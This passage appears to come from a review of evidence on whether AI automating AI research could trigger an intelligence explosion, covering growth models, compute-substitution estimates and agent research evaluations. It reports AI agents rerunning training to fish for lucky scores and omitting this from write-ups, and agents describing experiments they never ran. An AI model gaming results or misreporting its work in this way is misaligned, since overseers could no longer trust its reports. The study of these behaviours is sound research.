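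The efficiency ratio is the returns to research, *r*, applied to the cost of running AI. The capability ratio is the number of times the human limit on output doubles when cumulative research doubles. The smaller ratio determines the eventual acceleration, however large the other is. People always keep some share of the tasks in this model, but an explosion is still possible if that share shrinks fast enough.

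### Efficiency is closer to the threshold

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency ratio at 1.07 by dividing annual growth in efficiency (0.92) by annual growth in research staff (0.86), both in natural-log units. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. The estimate with half the weight, 1.17, is based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of better hardware. The lowest, 0.09, counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. Leaving it out would raise the ratio to about 1.26. Counting computing power for experiments as a research input, as Ho and Whitfill did, would lower the ratio to 0.8.

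Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. Tadepalli estimates from how long people took on 96 of METR's tasks that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. With *σ* at 0.61, the capability ratio comes to 3.45.

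That margin is less secure than it looks, because only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Fitting the same curve only to tasks that took people over one hour cuts the ratio to about 1.4. So does assuming that no task can make up for another, and making both changes cuts it to about 0.5.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the plausible ranges. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 percent of them, and the efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, since the ranges only span the published evidence. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, and knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 percent.

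Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to prevent an explosion could therefore restrain efficiency. At the central estimate, a 6 percent cut in the efficiency ratio would be enough. But at a ratio of exactly 1, progress settles at a steady percentage rate, which could still be very fast. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

The estimate for capability depends most on the assumption that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that a two-hour horizon does not mean AI can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear goals and automatic scoring, which choosing a research direction lacks. If AI failed to learn a few tasks like this, however long its horizon became,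 the human share would stop shrinking and the laboratory in the table would be the better guide.

### Inventing a training method

Two groups tested AI on this less clearly defined kind of work in 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI asked whether a model could match a recent human invention it had never seen. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

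OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Each had to come up with a technique for post-training, the stage after a model's main training run, and improve on a strong baseline. The models had to find ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. Epoch then compared their gains with those of SDPO.

On a generous count, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. Epoch reduced the figure to 15 percent after comparing scores at similar training times, because Sol's method made training much slower, and excluding gains from outside the scope of the task. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

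Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. In their working notes, both predicted this effect, and Fable 5 described the purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats in passing, and Sol's left them out. Someone would have to check all of this work by hand, which would offset some of the labor that AI supplies.

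By the time Epoch finished its report, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without crediting it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. No model matched the original result, and giving Fable 5 the text of the paper did not close the gap. The models had trouble getting a known idea to work as well as its inventors had, so a shortage of ideas can't be the only obstacle.

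Epoch used one successful paper as its standard, which is demanding. Another human team given the same question and GPU time might well have missed SDPO too, so 15 percent is hard to interpret without results from such teams. Anthropic also deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If Epoch tested the limited version, Fable 5's score may understate what the underlying model could do.

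### Answering unpublished questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, wanted a test that gave agents no score to optimize. Submitting AI-written papers to conferences, one option, is unreliable because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes, and because reviewers are inconsistent. When the NeurIPS machine-learning conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try.

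Kirgis and colleagues instead gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the answer as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation, and they ran it on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables and spreadsheets no longer resembles the earlier data.

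Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model usage, additional GPU time and full web access. It searched the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one software bug it could not get around, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but they did none of the research engineering. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

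The authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches. But each agent tried its most ambitious idea first, tested it on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and dropped it when the result was weak.

The agent studying personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours. It still had 110 hours left, but it then argued that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second agent's paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

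The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. More money or time would probably have made the paper longer without fixing its faults.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-shift question with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software in case their own software had limited the first model. Sol used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days and also failed to produce anything new. It reported a negative result honestly, whereas in Epoch's test it hid its repeated runs. This may be because Epoch gave Sol a number to raise and Kirgis and colleagues did not.

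Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. However, they published the reviews and as much of the agents' logs as they could, and the scores were low enough that a somewhat kinder reviewer would still have rejected both papers. It is less clear how much progress at AI companies depends on this kind of open-ended question. If most of it comes from improving results on well-defined measures, the agents' failure at open-ended research matters less.

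### From failed projects to a rate of progress

An AI that fails to complete a project may still be able to do many of its tasks. In the laboratory with 80 percent capability, AI could not finish a single project alone, but enough AI labor would raise output to almost 25 times what the 100 people could produce by themselves. The two tests are therefore much stronger evidence against full automation by mid-2026 than against a large speed-up.

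They also measure capability at only one time, while Tadepalli's condition depends on how fast the human share is shrinking. An agent can fail a project both when people still have to do 40 percent of the tasks and when they have to do only 5 percent. Repeating a test would help, but Epoch can't reuse SDPO on models that have read about it, and a new question may be easier or harder than the old one. Shadow evaluations also need a new unpublished paper each time, because models may have read about a published one.

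In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers found many of the faults that human experts found, although they gave serious and minor faults similar weight. This hints at one way later models could improve, because a reviewer that could reliably recognize good research could supply the training signal that open-ended work lacks. However, Kirgis and colleagues tested the reviewers on only two papers, both bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

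Later tests of complete research projects have mostly had the same outcome. According to Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026), an AI-written news summary, nine agents submitted 135 papers on open questions from US national laboratories. None met all the experts' requirements, and 114 failed an integrity check. Several agents described experiments they had never run. GPT-6 Astra did best. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to train a small model as quickly as possible without internet access. Results varied widely between models, but the winning techniques all resembled published ones.

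A test that gives partial credit shows faster change. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on Epoch's own work, such as planning research projects. AI had failed every task in an earlier trial, but by October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65 percent. The comparison is rough because Epoch expanded the set of tasks between the two trials.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. A list of research tasks, each marked with how far AI can do it, would come closer to the data needed for Tadepalli's model. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 categories for this purpose but published only the totals. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, Ho (2026) proposes a way to track automation, named after the US government's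 database of occupations and their tasks.

OpenAI has released some figures by type of task. Fortune reported that in September, more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI published further results in November in *Research acceleration* (2026), which Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help and 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

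The failures in inference coding may matter for efficiency as well as capability, because better inference code makes AI labor cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues expected some of AI's biggest early gains in this area. If agents still fail at most of the difficult work, people remain a bottleneck in improving efficiency, which Tadepalli found was closer to the threshold than capability.

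## Whether more researchers can make up for scarce computing power: Whitfill and Wu's estimates

In Tadepalli's model, AI researchers need chips to run on, but testing their ideas takes no computing power. Real laboratories use a lot of it for tests. Researchers can't work out on paper whether a new architecture or mix of training data will produce a better model, so they train models with and without the change and compare them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs and 90 percent went to experiments, meaning any training that did not directly shape a released model.

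In a software-only loop, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but those researchers have to test their ideas on a fixed stock of chips. How much this slows the loop depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

### Two inputs and a ceiling

Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With *K* for experimental computing power and *L* for research labor, research output is

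$$F = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here *α* is the weight on computing power (not capability, as in Tadepalli's formula), and *σ* measures how easily labor replaces computing power. The table sets *α* to 0.5, holds *K* at 1 and adds researchers.

| Research labor (*L*) | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.83 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
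| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 6 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 32 | None | None |

When *σ* is below 1, *ρ* is negative, so *L*^*ρ* shrinks toward zero as *L* grows. Output then approaches a ceiling of *α*^(1/*ρ*) times *K*, however many researchers are added. At *σ* = 1 the formula becomes *K*^*α* *L*^(1−*α*), which grows without limit as *L* grows. Davidson and Houlden used this case with equal weights, so a 30-fold gain in thinking speed made progress only 5.5 times as fast in their simulation, 5.5 being the square root of 30.

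The ceiling also depends heavily on *α*. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds on computing, the ceiling at *σ* = 0.83 drops from 32 to 7.6.

Replacing *L* with *F* in Jones's equation shows when a software-only loop can keep accelerating. If *σ* is above 1, the condition is still that *r* exceeds 1. If *σ* equals 1, the condition becomes (1 − *α*)*r* > 1. This explains the threefold cut in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, because a weight of two thirds on computing leaves a third of *r*. If *σ* is below 1, acceleration can last only if *β* is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed group of human researchers would already produce accelerating progress, which is hard to believe.

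### What the companies' spending implies

Parker Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to estimate *σ* directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a few months before Whitfill's article with Ho. They used data through 2024 on four companies, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek.

Their method assumes that a company buys its research as cheaply as it can. When one input becomes cheaper relative to the other, the company shifts toward it, and *σ* determines how far. With *w* for the wage and *p* for the price of computing,

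$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

If wages double relative to the price of computing, computing power per employee rises by 41 percent when *σ* is 0.5, doubles when *σ* is 1 and quadruples when *σ* is 2. So one can estimate *σ* by comparing how the two ratios changed over time.

This method gave an estimate of 2.58 for *σ*. At that value, labor and computing power would be easy to substitute for each other, and a shortage of chips would not by itself stop an intelligence explosion.

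In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced *K* with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. They did this because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. This version gave a *σ* of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

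Companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing, which supports opposite conclusions in the two versions. The first version is based on the price of a unit of computing, which was falling steeply relative to wages. Companies were therefore moving toward the cheaper input, as one would expect if computing and researchers are good substitutes. The second version is based on the cost of one near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew faster than computing prices fell. By this measure, companies were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests they could not do without it.

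Whitfill and Wu do not say which version is right. They have better data for the first, but adding the size of training runs to the equation lowered *σ* from 2.58 to about zero, and they point out that *σ* should not have changed if raw computing power were the correct input.

An assumption about the data weakens that test. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Training computing therefore appears on both sides of the second equation, and any error in it tends to lower the second estimate, whichever version is right. The assumption also makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which Whitfill and Wu warn could make the second estimate badly wrong.

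The one-third ratio also seems inconsistent with the estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing went to experiments in the same year, although the two sources may divide research from training differently. If the ratio was wrong but steady, the error changes only the constant in the equation, but if the ratio drifted over the decade, both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates could be off.

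Using only the years from 2020 on lowers the first estimate to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. Calculating the price of computing differently gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe that result as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies a ceiling on output. The ceiling would be high, though, at more than 300 times the starting output if the two inputs have equal weight.

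These estimates rest on fewer than 30 yearly observations from four companies. The staff counts include people who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu had to piece together many of the wages from job postings and salary websites. Prices and purchases may also have moved together for reasons unrelated to substitution. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using local wages for skilled workers to predict what the companies paid, which gave estimates of 2.77 and 0.13.

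By 2026 Whitfill and Wu had joined Cunningham's group, which calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues would rather see AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power, then compare the teams' output. Companies could run this experiment more cheaply by using AI labor instead of human labor. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

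### Researchers who need fewer experiments

Whitfill and Wu's model treats all labor as equal in quality, which leaves out the best reason to expect a software-only loop to get past the ceiling. A better researcher picks more informative experiments, stops failures early and sometimes knows the result without running the experiment. In the formula, this has the same effect as increasing *K*. The ceiling is proportional to *K*, so researchers who get twice as much from each experiment double the ceiling. If what they got from each experiment rose in proportion to *A*, the ceiling would rise as fast as the supply of AI labor. The condition for acceleration would then again be *r* > 1, even with *σ* at 0.5.

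Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues against applying estimates from other industries to AI. A common estimate of *σ* for American manufacturing is about 0.7, which would limit AI software progress to about six times its current speed. But economists base such estimates on factories that hired more workers, not smarter ones, and the ratio of labor to capital in their data typically varies only about twofold. In AI research, worker quality may matter a great deal. The median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company.

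Forethought also points out that more efficient software allows more experiments with the same computing power. If an algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Forethought considers any ceiling below a tenfold speed-up implausible and thinks *σ* is most likely between 0.83 and 1. On that basis, it gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software progress alone could be equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training computing power within a year.

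It also argues that the exact value of *σ* within this range makes little difference until AI labor is more than a thousand times the human contribution. That seems to understate the difference, since in the table a thousandfold increase in labor multiplies output by 10 at *σ* = 0.83 and by 32 at *σ* = 1.

In October 2026, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much AI has improved at choosing experiments, separately from coding. The model under test acts as a researcher and describes each experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 (an Nvidia data-center chip) and reports the result. The researcher studies the result and designs the next experiment, until the run has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

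The eight tasks cover topics such as selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn kept the details secret so that future models could not train on them. They recruited 24 human experts, many of whom had recently worked at leading AI companies. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same budget and the same coding agent. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

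A model that needs 20 hours of chip time to match a score the baseline reached in 40 gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It declined one of the eight tasks, but comparing everyone on the other seven gives almost the same result. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a run by an expert, including the expert's pay.

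The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued and carried over to research at AI companies, a fixed stock of chips would soon matter much less. But the quality of the models' final results, compared with the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models are quickly getting faster at matching an expert's result but are improving slowly at surpassing it. A self-improving system would have to surpass experts' results as well as match them quickly, because the easy improvements run out.

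TasteVal also doesn't count the computing power the model uses to think against its 40-hour budget, which covers only experiments. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, the experiments cost at most $100 of the $282 spent, so most of the money went to running the agents. In a software-only loop, thinking and experiments would compete for the same chips.

One of Whitfill and Wu's side experiments comes close to measuring this substitution directly. They made Claude Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, and it used experimental computing power 1.38 times as efficiently, at 53 percent higher total cost. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there could be no gain.

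Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether models can do without experiments by predicting the results. They asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same run. The best models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess, which assumes that the last score will repeat, and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend holds, the best models will have closed 90 percent of the gap by about October 2030. This is much slower than a doubling every three months.

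The tasks are also easier than real research because each has a clear score that takes minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's multiplier fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts the models were compared with had seen the scores.

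The models have habits that would do more harm outside the benchmark. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it had little basis for separating real gains from random variation.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 AI submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the result may not reflect a lack of creativity in the AIs. Forty hours of chip time may be too little for invention, or these tasks may not reward it.

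TasteVal supplies the problem, so it does not test how well a researcher chooses one. A poor choice of problem can waste far more computing power than a badly designed experiment. Anthropic tested a version of this skill in August 2026 with 92 pairs of research proposals on AI safety. The best model agreed with experienced researchers about which proposal was better 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for other researchers.

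### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Good experimental design saves computing power only if what researchers learn from small models also holds for large ones. Some of the most important algorithms show most of their benefit only in large training runs. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (November 2026) raised this as a problem for AI researchers with small experiment budgets. They might test a valuable idea on a small model, see little improvement and abandon it.

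The main evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study had found that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team tried to identify the inventions responsible. They took a small modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and swapped out its newer components one at a time. Most components improved efficiency less than twofold. All the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer itself, together improved it less than tenfold in models of this size.

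They then compared transformers of several sizes with LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced after 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the two curves to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352.

The second large gain came from changing how developers divide computing power between model size and training data. A rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 favored bigger models, while the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 gave more weight to data. The two rules perform about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's group tested, but by 2023 the newer one gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

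The factor of 352 is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, far smaller than any leading language model of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues also note that researchers know much less about tuning LSTMs at large scale, and that better tuning might narrow the gap.

But their own method partly answers Forethought's worry. They trained small models and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. An AI researcher could likewise test each idea at several model sizes and look at how the gain changes with size, as well as how large it is.

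Kaplan's rule shows how this can fail. Kaplan's group looked at trends across model sizes but found the wrong one, partly because their models were too small. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some algorithms might make small models worse and large models better. To find such an algorithm, a laboratory might have to use a lot of computing power on an idea that had failed every small-scale test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past advances took a lot of computing power to develop and validate.

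TasteVal does not measure how well AI would handle this. Forty hours on one H100 allows roughly 10²⁰ operations, about a hundredth of the 2023 training budget in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation. A model could do very well on the benchmark by finding improvements that would not help in a large training run.

Scale dependence also weakens one of Forethought's arguments against Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. Forethought reasons that if such experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress would have slowed. But measured progress can continue without new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that all use the same algorithm. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year,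 because the algorithm's advantage over LSTMs increases with scale, but their efficiency relative to simpler transformers doesn't grow at all. Steady progress measured against LSTMs is therefore poor evidence that researchers had all the experiments they needed.

If past progress depended on growing computing power, progress during an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips should be slower than the historical record suggests. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that each increase in scale may also make new algorithms worth finding. A software-only feedback loop that began after a large expansion of computing power might be able to find many of them. They would also be easier to notice, since even a badly built transformer clearly beats an LSTM in a large enough training run.

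A developer with a fixed stock of chips could still run large experiments by setting aside much of that stock to test its most promising ideas at close to full size. It could test only a few ideas this way, so it would depend heavily on good judgment in choosing them, and even the best researchers would have to wait for each run to finish.

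## How long one round of improvement takes: Ord's model

That wait is part of the generation time, the time one round of improvement takes, from when a system starts work to when its improved successor does. In Jones's equation, which leaves this time out, a software gain enlarges the research workforce as soon as someone finds it. In practice, a better training method doesn't produce better researchers until a developer has trained a model with it, which can take months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) works out how much difference this delay makes.

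### Smooth growth and growth in rounds

Ord starts from the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p$$

where *A* measures the AI's ability and *k* is a constant. Forethought's software equation has this form, with *p* above 1 whenever *r* is above 1. To find how long *A* takes to grow from *A*₀ to infinity, one adds up the time each small gain takes:

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{kA^p} = \frac{A_0^{1-p}}{k(p-1)} \qquad (p > 1)$$

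The total time is finite because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. If *p* is 2, as in the steepest case of Bostrom's equation, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so a process whose first doubling takes 6 months reaches infinity after 12 months. Mathematicians call this end point a singularity, though Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects *A* to become infinite in reality.

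If the same system improves in monthly rounds, it works for a month at the pace its ability allows, and the improved version starts work at the beginning of the next month.

| Month | Ability, smooth growth | Ability, monthly rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 11 | 12 | 4.9 |
| 12 | Infinite | 6.9 |
| 15 | – | 55 |
| 18 | – | 5.9 million |

Larger gains per round would make the numbers in the last column bigger but never infinite, because only a finite number of monthly rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. But the rounds do little to limit growth. They delay the surge by a few months, after which ability grows a hundred-thousandfold in a single quarter.

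The same thing happens if growth is smooth but improvements take effect late. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed Jones's equation so that the research workforce depends on how good the software was some months earlier, while the difficulty of finding ideas depends on how good it is now. They proved that any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity. With an illustrative *r* of 1.386 and no delay, the software becomes infinitely good after about 17 months. With a 3-month delay, it is only about ten times as good after 17 months as it was at the start, and in the long run its level squares roughly every 6.4 months.

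That proof applies only if all feedback passes through the delay, so it does not cover a system that also has an instantaneous channel. AI developers do have some very fast ways of improving their systems.

Smooth equations can also produce faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. One example is *dA/dt* = *A* log *A*, which might apply if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log *A*. Ord considers such growth a narrow exception among smooth equations, but it is the usual result of accelerating growth when rounds have a fixed length.

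### The conditions for unlimited growth

A singularity is possible again if the rounds get shorter. Let *T*ₙ be the generation time of round *n* and Δ*A*ₙ the ability gained in that round. Ord's theorem is that *A* grows past every limit before some finite date if and only if

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

The generation times have to add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit before a fixed date. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many steps. The gains also have to add up to infinity, which Ord calls the boundlessness condition.

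Endless rounds of improvement fit into a finite time only if the rounds shrink fast enough. Rounds of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 of a year and so on take about 1.64 years in total, but with rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total grows without limit. The gains from each round can be modest, since even gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up without limit.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, and Ord gives two examples that show how sharp the boundary is. In the first, round *n* takes 1/*n* years and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*, yet there is no singularity. In the second, round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n*, and there is a singularity. If both start with *A* at 1, then after four rounds, or about two years, the first has passed 10⁶⁰⁰, while the second has reached about 3 and is still a century from its singularity.

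So the theorem describes where a process ends up if it continues forever, but implies very little about the next few years. In July 2026, Ord told podcast host Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. The theorem alone isn't enough to establish that conclusion, because an explosion only requires progress to keep accelerating for a substantial period. Ord also warns in his paper that there could be danger without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

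### Solomonoff's example and a shortest possible round

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an explosion driven by shrinking rounds in 1985. As Ord retells it, computers double in speed every two years, and at some point AI takes over the research that keeps this going. The AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of speed halves the time until the next one. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on:

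$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later found that there can be a limit date even if speed does not double every round. If the *n*th generation of computers is *n*² times as fast as the first, the limit comes after 3.3 years. If it is only *n* times as fast, there is no limit date.

Real chip research has needed more and more people and money for each doubling, and a factory takes time to produce a new chip however fast its designers think. Suppose that no round can take less than 3 months. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and the fifth also takes 3. After 4 years, when Solomonoff's series reaches infinity, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start.

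| Shortest possible round | Speed after 4 years | Speed after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 32 | 512 |
| 1 month | 64 | 262,144 |
| 1 week | 256 | About 10¹⁸ |
| None | Infinite | – |

After 4 years, the level reached with a minimum round length of one week is only 8 times the level reached with a minimum of 3 months. After 5 years, it is about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as high. The gap widens this much because growth is exponential once rounds stop getting shorter, and the minimum round length sets the growth rate.

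Burtsev reaches a similar limit from the feedback between development cycles. If each cycle takes time *τ* and returns *R* times the gain of the last one, gains can grow at a rate of at most ln(*R*)/*τ*, however much money or labor a developer adds. With *R* at 1.5 and a 6-month cycle, gains take at least 10 months to double. Only a shorter cycle or stronger feedback would reduce that time.

A floor also makes some forecasts look harder to achieve. Davidson and Houlden gave a 20 percent chance of ten years' worth of progress within one year. They describe a recent year of progress as a roughly tenfold increase in effective compute, so ten years' worth is a factor of about 10¹⁰. With 3-month rounds, each of the year's four rounds has to deliver a 316-fold gain. Monthly rounds would each need a sevenfold gain, and weekly rounds a 56 percent gain. The outcome they consider more likely, three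 years' worth of progress in one, needs less than a sixfold gain per round even with 3-month rounds. Generation time is therefore a much stronger objection to the extreme forecast than to the moderate one.

### Loops that take seconds and loops that take decades

AI development contains many feedback loops, and in Ord's model their generation times (how long one round takes) range from seconds to decades. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions, in seconds. Designing a better pretraining process takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, could take decades. An AI could also fine-tune its own weights or design better chips for existing factories.

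The fast loops probably fail the boundlessness condition, though they might seem to satisfy the Zeno condition almost automatically. A scaffold can help a model make better use of its existing abilities, but each model presumably has a best scaffold, and a loop that takes seconds would get close to it quickly. Further progress then requires a new model, whose scaffold the fast loop can improve in turn. Ord offers this as a judgment, without data.

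*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from 12 programs in which a fixed language model repeatedly revises its own earlier solutions. The programs were tested on five tasks, such as packing circles into a square and finding a short route through 100 cities. New solutions became more alike as the runs went on. Forcing the programs to keep a more varied stock of solutions rarely improved the final score, and runs that began badly tended to end badly. Because the models were revising answers to a problem rather than their own scaffolds, the study shows only that a fast loop around an unchanging model can get stuck.

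AI might speed up slow loops, which have more room for improvement. Eth and Davidson considered the possibility that each AI speeds up the training of its successor, so that rounds keep getting shorter. Ord expects the length of a round to reach a minimum here too. Developers can also use an efficiency gain to train a bigger model in the same time, which doesn't shorten the round. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), from the research organization GovAI, cites a 2025 forecast by Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman that the largest training runs would probably stop getting longer by around 2027, which would end one trend toward longer rounds.

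### Phases and ceilings

If generation times can fall a long way but not to zero, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases. At first, growth is exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds shorten toward machine speed and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate. Finally, ability levels off near a ceiling. In Solomonoff's example with a 3-month floor, the second phase is over in less than four years, and computers then double in speed every 3 months until something else stops them.

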